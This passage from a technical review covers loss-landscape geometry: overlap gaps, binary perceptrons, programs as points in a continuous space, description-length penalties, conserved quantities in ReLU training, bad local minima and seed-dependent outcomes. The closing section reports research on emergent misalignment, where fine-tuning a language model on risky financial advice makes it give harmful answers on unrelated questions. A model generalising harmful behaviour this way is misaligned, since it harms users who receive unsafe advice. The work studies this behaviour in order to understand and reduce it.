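Some problems have an overlap gap but are still easy to solve. The best-known example is a system of random parity equations, each of which requires the product of a few ±1 variables to have a given sign. If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, multiplying signs becomes addition modulo 2, and the equations become linear. Gaussian elimination, which eliminates one variable at a time, then solves them quickly, even when every solution differs from every other in a fixed fraction of the variables.

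This doesn't contradict the argument about stable algorithms, because Gaussian elimination isn't stable. Take the equations w₁ = 1, w₁w₂ = 1, w₂w₃ = 1 and so on up to w_n. Their only solution has every variable equal to +1. If we change the first equation to w₁ = −1, the only solution has every variable equal to −1. Gaussian elimination is exact and easily finds both solutions, so changing one sign in its input changes every variable in its output.

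For some time, the only known exception was parity equations, whose algebraic structure makes them look like a special case. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (2024) shows that finding the shortest path between two points in a random graph is also an exception, even though it lacks such structure. The near-shortest paths form well-separated clusters, but standard algorithms find the shortest one quickly. In sparse random graphs, even low-degree polynomials can solve the problem, although gap arguments often rule out this kind of algorithm.

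An overlap gap is therefore evidence that a problem is hard, but proving anything about a particular algorithm requires further facts. The algorithm must be stable enough that it cannot jump across the gap, and it must succeed often enough that it doesn't just fail on the datasets where its output would have to cross. Gong and colleagues could not easily use a gap for isolated perceptron solutions, because the argument also needs distances between solutions of different datasets, and isolation only restricts distances between solutions of the same dataset.

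### When the data follow a rule

So far the desired signs were random, so there was nothing to learn beyond the training data. Malatesta and colleagues also study data that follow a rule, in which a second binary perceptron with random weights, the teacher, supplies the desired signs. The perceptron in training is the student. The teacher's weights are always a solution. A student's error rate on new inputs is the angle between its weights and the teacher's, divided by π. A student that agrees with the teacher on 95 per cent of its weights has an overlap of 0.9 and gets about 14 per cent of new inputs wrong.

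According to replica calculations for large perceptrons, the problem passes through four ranges as the amount of data grows.

| Patterns per weight | Solutions | Search |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.154 | a wide region and many isolated solutions | finds solutions in the wide region |
| 1.154 to 1.249 | the teacher and other isolated solutions | stable algorithms should fail |
| 1.249 to 1.492 | only the teacher | stable algorithms should fail |
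| above 1.492 | only the teacher | message passing finds the teacher |

Above 1.249 patterns per weight, the teacher is the only solution, so it is as isolated as a solution can be. Algorithms fail to find it between 1.249 and 1.492 patterns per weight but find it easily above 1.492. More data make the correct value of each weight easier to infer, so the search becomes easier even though the solution remains just as isolated.

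At 1.154 patterns per weight, the wide region still exists, but every setting in it now makes some training errors. Malatesta and colleagues found settings in this region with a message-passing algorithm that tolerates errors, including at densities where the teacher is the only solution and stable algorithms should fail to find it. These settings had low error rates on new inputs, but a search that requires zero training error would reject them.

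## Programs and exact rules as points in a continuous space

A computer program, like a setting of two-valued weights, can change only in jumps, because there is nothing halfway between one symbol of its code and another. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) points out that the set of program codes therefore has no useful geometry, so it embeds the codes in a larger, continuous space of "noisy" codes. In that space we can ask what surrounds a program and whether it is isolated.

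### From exact codes to noisy codes

Clift and colleagues work with Turing machines, a minimal model of a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, and is always in one of a few internal states. For each combination of symbol and state, a table gives the symbol to write, the next state, and whether to move left, move right or stay. This table is the program's code, and a second machine, called a universal Turing machine, runs it.

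In one of their tasks, detectA, the machine must accept strings of As and Bs that contain an A and reject the rest. With three symbols (A, B and blank) and two states (accept and reject), the table has six rows. Each row can be filled in 18 ways, so there are 18^6 (about 34 million) codes. One correct machine starts in the reject state and moves right past every B. If it finds an A, it switches to accept and stays where it is.

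The embedding has three steps.

1. Replace each entry in the table with a probability distribution. "Accept" might become "accept with probability 0.99, reject with probability 0.01".
2. Run the universal machine on this table. Every time it looks up an entry, it draws a fresh value from that entry's distribution.
3. After a fixed number of steps, compute the probability of each final state. This is a polynomial in the probabilities from step 1, so it changes smoothly with them.

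Each row of the detectA table has five free probabilities: two for the new symbol, one for the new state and two for the direction. The noisy codes therefore fill a 30-dimensional region, and the ordinary codes are its corners, where every probability is 0 or 1.

In a smaller example with only two noisy entries, Clift and colleagues take a machine that shifts a three-letter string to the left by the number in a counter and fills the gap with As, so a counter of 2 turns BAB into BAA. Let the counter be 2 with probability h and 0 otherwise, and let the string's first letter be A with probability k and B otherwise. The result starts with the original first letter with probability (1 − h)², the second letter with probability 2h(1 − h), and the third with probability h². At h = ½ it starts with the second letter half the time, although neither counter value shifts the string by one place. The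 machine can shift once and then stop because it draws afresh at each step.

Suppose the correct result always starts with the third letter. Then every code with h = 1 is a solution, whatever k is, because two shifts push the first letter out. These solutions form one edge of the square of possible values (h, k). The ends of the edge are two ordinary programs, one with A as the first letter and one with B. Changing one program into the other takes a discrete step, but in the noisy space the edge is a continuous path of solutions between them.

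The same thing happens on a larger scale in detectA. The machine described above is never in the accept state while reading a B or a blank, so two of its six rows have no effect. The machine stays correct if we fill them in any of 18² = 324 ways, or with any mixture of these, which gives a connected, 10-dimensional family of solutions. Clift and colleagues describe a 14-dimensional family for the same task, and they say that picturing the solutions of such problems as isolated points is a false intuition.

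### Why every correct program is a critical point

A critical point is a point where the gradient vanishes. To show that correct programs are critical points, Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, use the loss

H(w) = the average over inputs x of (probability of a wrong answer on x)².

A correct program never gives a wrong answer, so H is zero there, and because H averages squares, its gradient is zero too. In the shift example, let h = 1 − ε and let all strings be equally likely. For the half of strings whose second and third letters differ, the chance of error is about 2ε, so H is about ½(2ε)² = 2ε². The loss curves upwards in h and is flat in k.

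The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, does not vanish this way. If the chance of error is p, the loss is −log(1 − p), which is about p when p is small, so it rises from the corner at a constant slope. Murfet and Troiani therefore add a tiny fixed chance of error to both the target and the model. The logarithmic loss, measured from its minimum, is then within constant factors of H near a correct program.

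The curvature at a program depends on how the program responds to single errors. For each possible misreading i of a table entry, let g_i(x) be the number of points in the run on input x at which making that misreading once leads to a wrong answer. The second derivative of H in directions i and j is twice the average of g_i(x)g_j(x) over the inputs. If no g_i is a weighted sum of the others, H curves upwards in every direction, and the program is an isolated solution. Murfet and Troiani interpret this condition to mean that different parts of the code have different effects.

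Murfet and Troiani work out all 30 directions for the detectA machine, using the six strings of length one or two and running the machine for two steps. Of the 30 possible misreadings, 24 never change an answer on their own. Three of the remaining six affect only the string BA, so they produce a single curved direction between them. That leaves four curved directions out of 30, which Murfet and Troiani call remarkable. But at least 24 directions had to be flat for any correct program on these inputs, because each g_i is a list of only six numbers, one per string, and at most six such lists can be independent.

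Zero curvature also doesn't guarantee a path of solutions. Two misreadings can each be harmless on their own but cause an error together. On the string A, for example, the machine still accepts if it wrongly writes a B, unless it also misreads the row for a B in the accept state. Two of the 26 flat directions lead out of the space, because moving along them would require a negative probability.

### Same behaviour, different geometry

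Two programs can give the same answers and still respond differently to errors. Suppose each stores three copies of the correct answer. The first outputs copy 1, while the second outputs the majority value. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the probabilities of misreading copies 1, 2 and 3.

For the first program, H = w₁². The loss has curvature in one direction, and the solutions around the program fill a square, since w₂ and w₃ can take any value. The second program fails only if it misreads at least two copies, so H has no terms below fourth order and no curvature in any direction. Its solutions are three line segments that meet at the program, one for each copy that may be wrong. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being misread, the first program fails once in 100 runs and the second about once in 3,400.

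Murfet and Troiani prove more generally that if a program still answers correctly after any C errors, all terms of H below order 2(C + 1) vanish. The result covers only errors in a chosen set of entries, because no program can correct an error in its own last step. If a program handles two kinds of input with separate parts of its code, the second derivatives that mix the two parts are also zero. Such differences in geometry affect which program a Bayesian method favours, through a quantity called the learning coefficient.

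Murfet and Troiani's own pair of programs is weaker evidence. They compare the detectA machine with one that Clift and colleagues found by random sampling, which overwrites the letters with blanks as it goes. They compute the curvature in only one direction, where it is the same for both machines.

The geometry also depends on the universal machine. Murfet and Troiani describe one with a built-in table of answers that lets it skip part of a program's work. Errors in the skipped part then have no effect, so the structure of that part disappears from the landscape. Whether a program is isolated or connected therefore depends on the machine and the permitted errors, just as whether a setting of binary weights is isolated depends on how many weights we may flip at once.

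### When the exact rule is not a minimum

In these examples, every correct program had the lowest possible loss. In practice, the loss measures errors on a finite sample and often includes a penalty, so a correct rule may not be a minimum. For example, the two-weight model abx follows the rule y = x exactly at a = b = 1, but with the penalty at β = 0.1 the gradient there is (0.1, 0.1), and the model computes 0.9x at the minimum. More generally, a penalty on the squared weights pulls any nonzero weights towards zero, even where the data term has zero gradient.

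An answer of 0.9x may be close enough, but small errors can build up when a network applies a rule repeatedly. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) studies such a case using strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, written aⁿbⁿ. An LSTM, a network that carries a small memory from step to step, reads each string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol. Lan and colleagues set its weights by hand so that one memory cell adds 1 for every a and subtracts 1 for every b.

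At each step, an LSTM multiplies its memory by a gate value σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z depends on the weights. Perfect counting needs a gate of 1, which σ only approaches as z grows. Lan and colleagues use z = 127, which brings the gate within 10^(−55) of 1, so a computer rounds it to 1. A penalty on the weights lowers z. At z = 4.6 the gate is 0.99, and after 73 steps the first *a* adds only 0.48 to the count instead of 1.

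They also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the penalty, the amount of data and other settings. The best one was trained without a penalty and stopped early, when its loss on separate validation strings stopped improving. It was trained on strings up to n = 21 and handled strings correctly up to n = 72. At n = 73, it began to accept strings that were one b short. Its accuracy on tests up to n = 1,500 was 77.3 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the exact network.

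The table gives the lowest training loss that Lan and colleagues found in the surroundings of each network. The weight penalties have strength 0.1.

| Objective | Around the exact network | Around the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| prediction loss only | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| with a penalty on absolute weights (L1) | 250 | 16.7 |
| with a penalty on squared weights (L2) | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| with a penalty on description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

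Both standard penalties strongly favour the trained network over the exact one, although the trained network makes mistakes. The prediction loss alone doesn't favour the exact network either. Another trained network reached a prediction loss of 0.357 with a test accuracy of only 65 per cent.

### Counting bits instead of size

Description length, the objective in the last row, is the number of bits needed to encode the network plus the number needed to encode the data using the network. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction, so short fractions such as 3/10 take few bits.

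An example shows why this can protect an exact rule. In their data, a string stops growing with probability 0.3 at each step. Suppose that strings in a sample stop at 310 of 1,000 steps, and that a model stores the stopping probability as a single number. The prediction loss is lowest at 0.31, but the extra 0.01 is due to chance. Moving from 0.3 to 0.31 saves about a third of a bit on the data, but in their scheme the fraction 31/100 takes 27 bits and 3/10 only 15. Minimizing description length therefore keeps the value at 0.3. If the rate were still 31 per cent after 100,000 steps, the change would save 34 bits on the data, more than the 12 extra bits needed to store the fraction. A penalty on the number's size would instead pull it below 0.3.

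However, this objective has no useful gradient. Storing 0.3001 takes 55 bits, and fractions closer to 0.3 take more. Every network whose weights are short fractions is therefore at its own narrow local minimum, whether or not it computes the right rule.

In their second test, Lan and colleagues drew a plane through the exact network in two random directions and evaluated each objective on a grid of 51 by 51 points. The lowest point was the exact network under description length, but a different, less accurate network under the standard penalties. The result for description length follows partly from the measure itself, because a step in a random direction turns short fractions into long ones for any network. Lan and colleagues caution that they explored only part of the surface. Elsewhere, a network with perfect performance could be a better optimum of the standard penalties, and a faulty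 network could have a shorter description than the exact one.

### Training that starts from the answer

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested the objectives more directly by starting the search from exact networks. They used six languages:

- aⁿbⁿ, and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which needs two counters
- Dyck-1, correctly nested parentheses, and Dyck-2, which mixes parentheses and brackets
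- nested sums such as ((1+1)+1)
- a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

For each language, the experiments used a small recurrent network that reproduces the true probability of every next symbol. A genetic search repeatedly made random changes to a population of networks and kept the ones that scored better on the objective. This search doesn't need a gradient, so the objective can include description length. In one experiment, the whole population started as copies of the exact network, and the search could change only the weights. The table shows the percentage by which the selected network's prediction loss on test strings exceeded the theoretical optimum.

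| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Dyck-2 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 | 19.5 |
| nested sums | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 21.3 |
| English fragment | 0.8 | 12.7 | 39.3 | 38.4 |

The objectives barely differ on the two counting languages but differ widely on the last three. The exact size of the large gaps means little, because in every case above 2 per cent the network had given some correct symbol a probability of zero. This makes the loss infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced those zeros with 10^(−10).

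When the search could also add and remove neurons and connections, the gaps were at most 2.0 per cent for description length, 16.1 for L1, 21.3 for L2 and 39.4 without a penalty. Even with description length, the search did not always keep the exact rule. For Dyck-2, the exact network takes 579 bits and the training data another 2,122. The search replaced it with a network of 327 bits that needs 2,130 for the data. This total is lower, but the test loss is 2.0 per cent above the optimum. A shorter exact network might have a lower total than either, but the search didn't find one.

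Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent from exact networks for the first three languages, without a description-length term in the objective. The final gaps were 0.1 to 1.0 per cent without a penalty, 0.5 to 5.0 per cent with L1, and 0.3 to 4.4 per cent with L2. The weights hardly moved, and for aⁿbⁿ with L1 the sum of their absolute values fell only from 56.9 to 56.2. With either penalty, the drift mostly traded accuracy for smaller weights, as in the two-weight model.

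### Three reasons for missing a correct rule

Training can fail to find a rule that a network can express for three possible reasons. The rule may be isolated, with so few good parameter settings around it that a search is unlikely to find them. It may not be a minimum of the objective, so even a perfect search would not select it. Or it may be a minimum with good settings around it that the search still fails to reach. Starting training from a network that implements the rule exactly separates the second reason from the other two, because the search no longer has to find the rule. If training then moves to a worse solution, the rule is not a minimum of the objective.

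The experiments with exact networks support the second reason when training uses finite data and an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty. They show it only for the particular networks that the researchers built. Other weight settings could implement the same rule and incur a smaller penalty.

Those experiments did not test isolation, but research on transformers and parity comes closer. Parity is whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s, so changing any bit changes the answer. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) gives a four-layer transformer that computes parity and proves that one layer is not enough. But parameter settings that compute parity are rare. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that none of 10 million randomly sampled transformers did so. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*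 (2024) reports that rules this sensitive to single-bit changes have very sharp minima, and that small changes to one parameter of an earlier hand-built parity network greatly raised its loss.

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that for almost every weight setting of the transformers they study, sufficiently long inputs include some strings for which flipping any single bit hardly changes the output. Flipping any bit changes a string's parity, so the settings that compute parity at every length have zero volume, and random starting weights almost surely won't be among them. The same holds for the rule that returns the first bit. They conjecture that the settings that compute the majority rule have positive volume, which the theorem doesn't rule out, and transformers learned this rule reliably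 in their experiments.

Solutions that occupy zero volume need not be isolated, and training can still reach them. The hyperbola ab = 1 has zero area in the plane, yet none of its points is isolated, and gradient descent reaches it from almost any start. Kövér and colleagues conclude that parity is unlearnable, but the theorem concerns only the weights before training and doesn't establish where training can take them.

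There is some evidence for the third reason too. An earlier genetic search using description length failed to learn Dyck-2, which Abudy and colleagues attribute to the limits of the search. The same kind of search did find their exact network for Dyck-1. For programs, Clift and colleagues point out that gradient descent often fails to converge on complex tasks. They hypothesize that wrong programs in unusually flat regions may trap it.

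## Whether training can reach every solution

Even if a path of solutions joins two solutions, training may never follow it. A solution is reachable from a given start if training from that start ends there. A set of solutions can be connected even though training from each start reaches only one of them.

This happens in the two-weight model abx, with loss ½(ab − 1)². Suppose the steps of gradient descent are so small that the weights follow a smooth curve, known as gradient flow. The weights then change at the rates

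da/dt = −b(ab − 1), db/dt = −a(ab − 1).

Both a² and b² therefore change at the rate −2ab(ab − 1), so the difference a² − b² stays constant. If training starts at a = 2, b = 0.25, the difference is 3.9375, and the only solution with positive weights and this difference is about (2.044, 0.489). Training can't end at any other point on the same branch, including (1, 1).

This restriction does not matter here, because every point on the branch computes the same function. In a ReLU network, a similar restriction can prevent training from reaching any good solution.

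### A difference that stays constant for each neuron

Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Let u be the vector of one neuron's input weights and w the vector of its output weights. Rescaling the neuron, by multiplying u by a positive number s and dividing w by s, leaves the loss unchanged:

L(su, w/s) = L(u, w).

The left side doesn't depend on s, so its derivative with respect to s is zero. At s = 1 this gives

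u·∇ᵤL − w·∇_wL = 0,

where ∇ᵤL and ∇_wL are the parts of the gradient that belong to u and w. Under gradient flow, |u|² changes at the rate −2u·∇ᵤL and |w|² at the rate −2w·∇_wL. These rates are equal, so the quantity

c = |u|² − |w|²

is constant throughout training. Each hidden neuron has its own c, which its random starting weights determine.

The derivation uses only the rescaling symmetry, so it holds for any training data and any smooth loss that depends on the weights through the network's outputs. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) proves that there are no other independent quantities that gradient flow conserves regardless of the data.

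### Why an output weight may never change sign

Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024), in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, show that these constants can make the global minimum unreachable. If the network has a single output, w is one number and

w² = |u|² − c.

Suppose the output weight starts larger than the input weights, meaning w² > |u|². Then c is negative, and w² can never fall below −c. The output weight changes continuously and can't reach zero, so it can't change sign.

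For example, a neuron that starts with input weights (0.3, 0.4) and output weight 0.6 has c = 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11, so its output weight stays above √0.11, or about 0.33, throughout training. If the output weight starts at 0.4 instead, c is 0.09, and the output weight can pass through zero when the input weights have length 0.3.

The sign matters because ReLU never returns a negative number, so the neuron's contribution to the output always has the sign of w. The linear model abx doesn't have this problem because a can change sign even if b can't, so the product ab can end up positive or negative.

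With several outputs, one output weight can pass through zero while the others grow enough to keep |w|² above −c. The obstruction therefore applies only to networks with one output, which predict a single number or choose between two classes.

This constraint also differs from a loss barrier. Gradient flow can't lower w steadily from 0.6 to a negative value, even if that would reduce the loss the whole way, because the input weights would have to change in a way that keeps c constant.

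### How many pieces the constants create

Fixing c for every neuron confines training to a surface in parameter space. Nurisso and colleagues prove that, for a network with one output and more than one input, this surface has 2^m connected components, where m is the number of neurons with negative c. Each component corresponds to one combination of signs for those neurons' output weights, and training stays in the component where it starts.

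Most of these components are equivalent. If two components have the same number of positive signs, reordering the neurons and rescaling their weights can turn a network in one into a network in the other that computes the same function. That leaves m + 1 different cases, or 11 instead of 1,024. The components are pieces of the region open to training, not of the set of solutions, and some may contain no solution.

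To show this, Nurisso and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons to output −(x₁ + x₂) on 8,000 points with both inputs between 0 and 1. In one run, both neurons started with c = −0.1 and positive output weights, which then stayed positive. Such a network can't produce a negative output, so the best it can do is output 0 everywhere, with a mean squared error of about 1.17. When they started the second neuron with c = 0.1 instead, its output weight crossed zero and the network learned the function.

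They also trained networks with two to nine hidden neurons to classify breast cancer data, varying how many neurons had positive c and using 100 random starts for each combination. The average test loss fell as the number of neurons with positive c rose. The proportion of neurons with positive c made little difference, so adding neurons with negative c did not make up for having too few with positive c.

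Ordinary starting weights rarely keep training from reaching a solution. Kaiming initialization, a common way of choosing them for ReLU networks, makes output weights smaller as the hidden layer gets wider. For a network with ten hidden neurons, the formula of Nurisso and colleagues puts the chance that at least one neuron has negative c at about 60 per cent with two inputs, 10 per cent with ten and 2 per cent with hundreds. With hundreds of inputs and a hundred hidden neurons, the chance is practically zero.

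Extra width also helps if many neurons have a negative output weight c, because the task above needs only one. If the signs are random, all the output weights start positive in a quarter of networks with two neurons, but in only about one in a thousand with ten.

### Finite steps, penalties and noise

Real training takes steps of finite size, which do not conserve c exactly. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) shows that in the two-weight model, one step of size h multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − h²r², where r is the error ab − 1. From a = 2, b = 0.25, a step of size 0.1 lowers the difference from 3.9375 to about 3.928. As long as |hr| is below 1, the difference shrinks but keeps its sign. Each step then changes the larger weight by less than that weight's magnitude, so it still can't cross zero.

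Finite steps can do more for a ReLU neuron with several inputs. Let the loss be half the summed squared error of a network with one output. For each sample that activates the neuron, multiply the input vector by the network's error, and let G be the sum. One step then changes c to

c + h²(w²|G|² − (u·G)²).

If c is negative, |w| is larger than |u|, so the term in brackets is positive and each step raises c, unless G is zero. Enough steps can make c positive, after which the output weight can change sign.

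This may take a very long time, because the change in each step is proportional to h². In the two-neuron experiment, the step size was 0.01 and c changed by less than 1 per cent. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that, for stochastic gradient descent with bounded gradients, the total drift is at most proportional to h² times the number of steps. Halving the step size and taking twice as many steps therefore halves the bound.

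*Keep the Momentum* (2024) examines an MNIST classifier in which the differences stay almost constant even at fairly large step sizes, and change noticeably only near the step size at which training becomes unstable. With momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, no quantity is exactly conserved in that network.

Near the point of instability, gradient descent oscillates across the valley instead of settling on its floor. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) analyses the average path of these oscillations. In the two-weight model, the oscillation shrinks the difference between a² and b². At a solution, the curvature across the valley is a² + b², and a step of size h is stable only if this is at most 2/h. Once the curvature is low enough, the oscillation stops and the difference stops changing, usually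 at a nonzero value. At h = 0.9, the remaining difference can be at most 0.97. In small ReLU networks, the paper finds that c can drift up or down.

A penalty on the squared weights also changes c, but it doesn't remove the obstruction under gradient flow. If the penalty is (β/2)(|u|² + |w|²) for each neuron, c decays as e^(−2βt), so a negative c approaches zero but stays negative. The output weight can get much closer to zero than before, and a finite step or some noise might carry it past zero.

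The noise of stochastic gradient descent can also limit which connected solutions training reaches. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) shows that in the simplest case, with one input weight a and one output weight b, the noise makes |a² − b²| decay towards zero. If the model never fits the data perfectly, the noise persists and training drifts along the connected branch until |a| and |b| are equal. The endpoint then no longer depends on the starting point, so training reaches fewer solutions than it would without noise.

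For a neuron with several weights on each side, Ziyin and colleagues find that c moves towards a value, not necessarily zero, at which the gradient noise in the two layers balances. Adding the same amount of independent random noise to every weight instead makes c wander further and further from its starting value.

### Local minima that attract training

Training can also miss the global minimum by ending in a bad local minimum. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, study a case where this happens often. A student network learns to imitate a teacher network with M ReLU neurons. All output weights are fixed at 1, so the obstruction from c doesn't arise. The loss is the average squared error over the full normal distribution of inputs, so a shortage of data isn't the cause either.

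When the student and teacher networks each had 17 neurons, gradient flow from 10,000 random starts reached a global minimum, where the student is a copy of the teacher with its neurons reordered, in only 13 per cent of runs. The losses of the other runs clustered at a few distinct levels.

Each level corresponds to a particular number of anti-aligned neurons, which point partly away from the teacher neurons they should match. The other neurons adjust to offset this error. This removes the gradient that would otherwise turn the anti-aligned neurons around, so the arrangement is stable.

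The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with each number of anti-aligned neurons.

| Anti-aligned neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09 | 59.29 | 99.63 |
| 1 | 27.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 29.05 | 2.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 18.94 | 10.83 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 7.55 | 8.99 | 0.00 |

The table omits runs that ended elsewhere, about 19 per cent of those with 18 neurons. The gain from the second extra neuron is also less certain than it appears in the last column. In a comparison of training methods, plain gradient descent reached the global minimum in 64 per cent of runs with 18 neurons and 77.5 per cent with 19. Training the output weights as well raised these figures to 68 and 99.5 per cent.

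Huang and colleagues started at a local minimum, added an inactive neuron and moved all the weights slightly in random directions. Training then moved away from the minimum, whereas it returned there without the extra neuron, because the new neuron had created a path along which the loss decreases. Adding a neuron eliminates the whole family of minima with one anti-aligned neuron, but families with two or more can survive. Some of these minima exist only in the wider network, so looking for ways out of the original network's minima would not reveal them.

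These minima also attract stochastic gradient descent if its steps are small enough, because its path then approaches that of gradient flow. This happens when each step uses a new sample and the step size shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

### When the random seed decides the outcome

Researchers usually can't list the minima of larger models, but they can repeat training with different random seeds and compare the results. The seed determines the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many models that differed only in their seeds and found that the results often fell into two groups.

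In one task, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote the answer in reverse order and had markers to help match up the digits. The researchers trained 200 models of each size, each with a different random seed. At many sizes, the models split into a group that solved a large share of the 40-digit sums and another that solved few or none.

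As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups of runs first appeared abruptly, at three layers when Zhao and colleagues varied depth and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. Accuracy counts an answer with one wrong digit as wrong, but this strictness did not create the groups, which remained when the researchers measured the highest loss on any symbol of the correct answer. They found similar groups in a counting task with 250 seeds per model size.

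Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so they simulated separate runs with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model on one of several mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. They did this 80 times for each mixture, using models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters.

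When 5 per cent of the data came from MMLU, most of the smaller models scored near zero, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, the smaller models split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25 per cent or above, and a statistical test on their losses rejected the hypothesis that they formed a single group (p < 0.001). Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored around or above the level of guessing. The larger model consistently reached that level with only 10 per cent MMLU data.

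The 80 runs share most of their starting weights, so they show less variety than 80 full training runs might. They still show that one run, or the average of a few, can misrepresent what a training method produces.

### Why two groups do not prove two components

A split into two performance groups does not by itself show that the solutions form two connected components. Zhao and colleagues did not test paths between their groups. Across the 80 seeds, the distribution of loss on the training mixture had a single peak, unlike the distribution of loss on MMLU questions. Models with the same training loss can differ in a particular skill, and a path of models with that same loss may still connect them.

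In a model with two weights, a single connected component of solutions can split into two groups. Let f(x₁, x₂) = a³x₁ + b³x₂, and let the only training sample be the input (1, 1) with desired output 1. The solutions form one connected curve, a³ + b³ = 1. If the loss is half the squared error and both weights start positive, gradient flow keeps 1/a − 1/b constant.

If training starts with a = 0.01 and b = 0.02, this difference is 50, and training ends near a = 0.02 and b = 1. The trained model outputs almost 0 on the new input (1, 0), but almost 1 if we swap the starting weights. If each seed picks both starting weights at random between 0.01 and 0.02, about 95 per cent of runs give an output below 0.12 or above 0.88. The solutions in between, such as a = b ≈ 0.79, have the same loss and lie on the same curve, but training rarely ends there.

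Finding only one group of solutions doesn't prove there is only one component, because reordered copies of a network perform identically but may lie in separate components.

### Fine-tuned models that follow different strategies

Testing the loss between models gives more direct evidence. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) did this with BERT, an early pretrained language model. It compared copies that were fine-tuned (trained further) on the same task from the same pretrained weights. Their fine-tuning differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classification layer.

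The main task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another. A separate test contains pairs of sentences that share words but differ in meaning, such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that relies only on shared words will wrongly label the second as following from the first. Models with similar scores on the main task had very different scores on this test.

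Juneja and colleagues took the five models that did best on the test and the five that did worst, and measured the main task's loss along straight lines between them. There was generally little or no barrier between models in the same group of five, while the barrier between a good and a bad model tended to be large. Grouping a larger set of models by the barriers between them predicted the test results better than the flatness of the loss around each model did. Models that judged whether two questions were paraphrases formed similar groups.

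Longer training did not merge the groups. On the paraphrase task, some poorly generalizing models near the boundary drifted towards the better group, but models well inside either group moved further into their own group.

The training runs also missed better models nearby. On the straight line between two models that relied on shared words, there were models that relied on them less. Their loss on the word-overlap test was clearly lower than at either end of the line, although their accuracy was not always higher.

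These barriers separate the groups only along straight lines. As Juneja and colleagues note, curved paths of low loss generally join trained models. Reordered neurons probably do not explain the barriers, since a matching method found that the neurons within each attention head were already aligned, although the method could have missed a better ordering.

Later work by Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in transformers trained from scratch. The models learned to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary, and a rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other, and the test used questions for which the two rules give different results.

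When 90 per cent of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, most of the 80 six-layer models followed it on every test question, but some always followed the wrong rule. The seed determined which rule they learned. The three-layer models all clustered around 70 per cent accuracy and applied neither rule consistently. This experiment, too, measured the models' behaviour but not the loss between them.

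### Narrow and general solutions to one fine-tuning task

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful answers in one area, such as risky financial advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model could also fit the same data with a narrower solution, giving risky financial advice but otherwise behaving normally. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) cites Soligo et al. (2026) as showing that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability.

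Zhang and colleagues tried to steer training towards a less harmful solution by changing only the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the step size changes over time. Large steps might carry a model out of one minimum and into another. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice, using some schedules that lowered the step size smoothly, with or without restarts, and others that raised and lowered it in cycles.

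A lower training loss usually came with more harmful answers elsewhere, so a run could look safer just because it had learned less. Zhang and colleagues therefore searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better harmlessness or alignment score on unrelated questions. The largest such difference was small and shrank as they used more test questions, as one would expect if it came mostly from chance.

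The experiment showed no meaningful sign of an alternative minimum with less misalignment. The runs may all have reached the same minimum, or they may have reached different minima that all produce broad misalignment. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and it doesn't show whether a path of low loss connects the narrow solution to the general one.

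## Arguments that assume one smooth minimum

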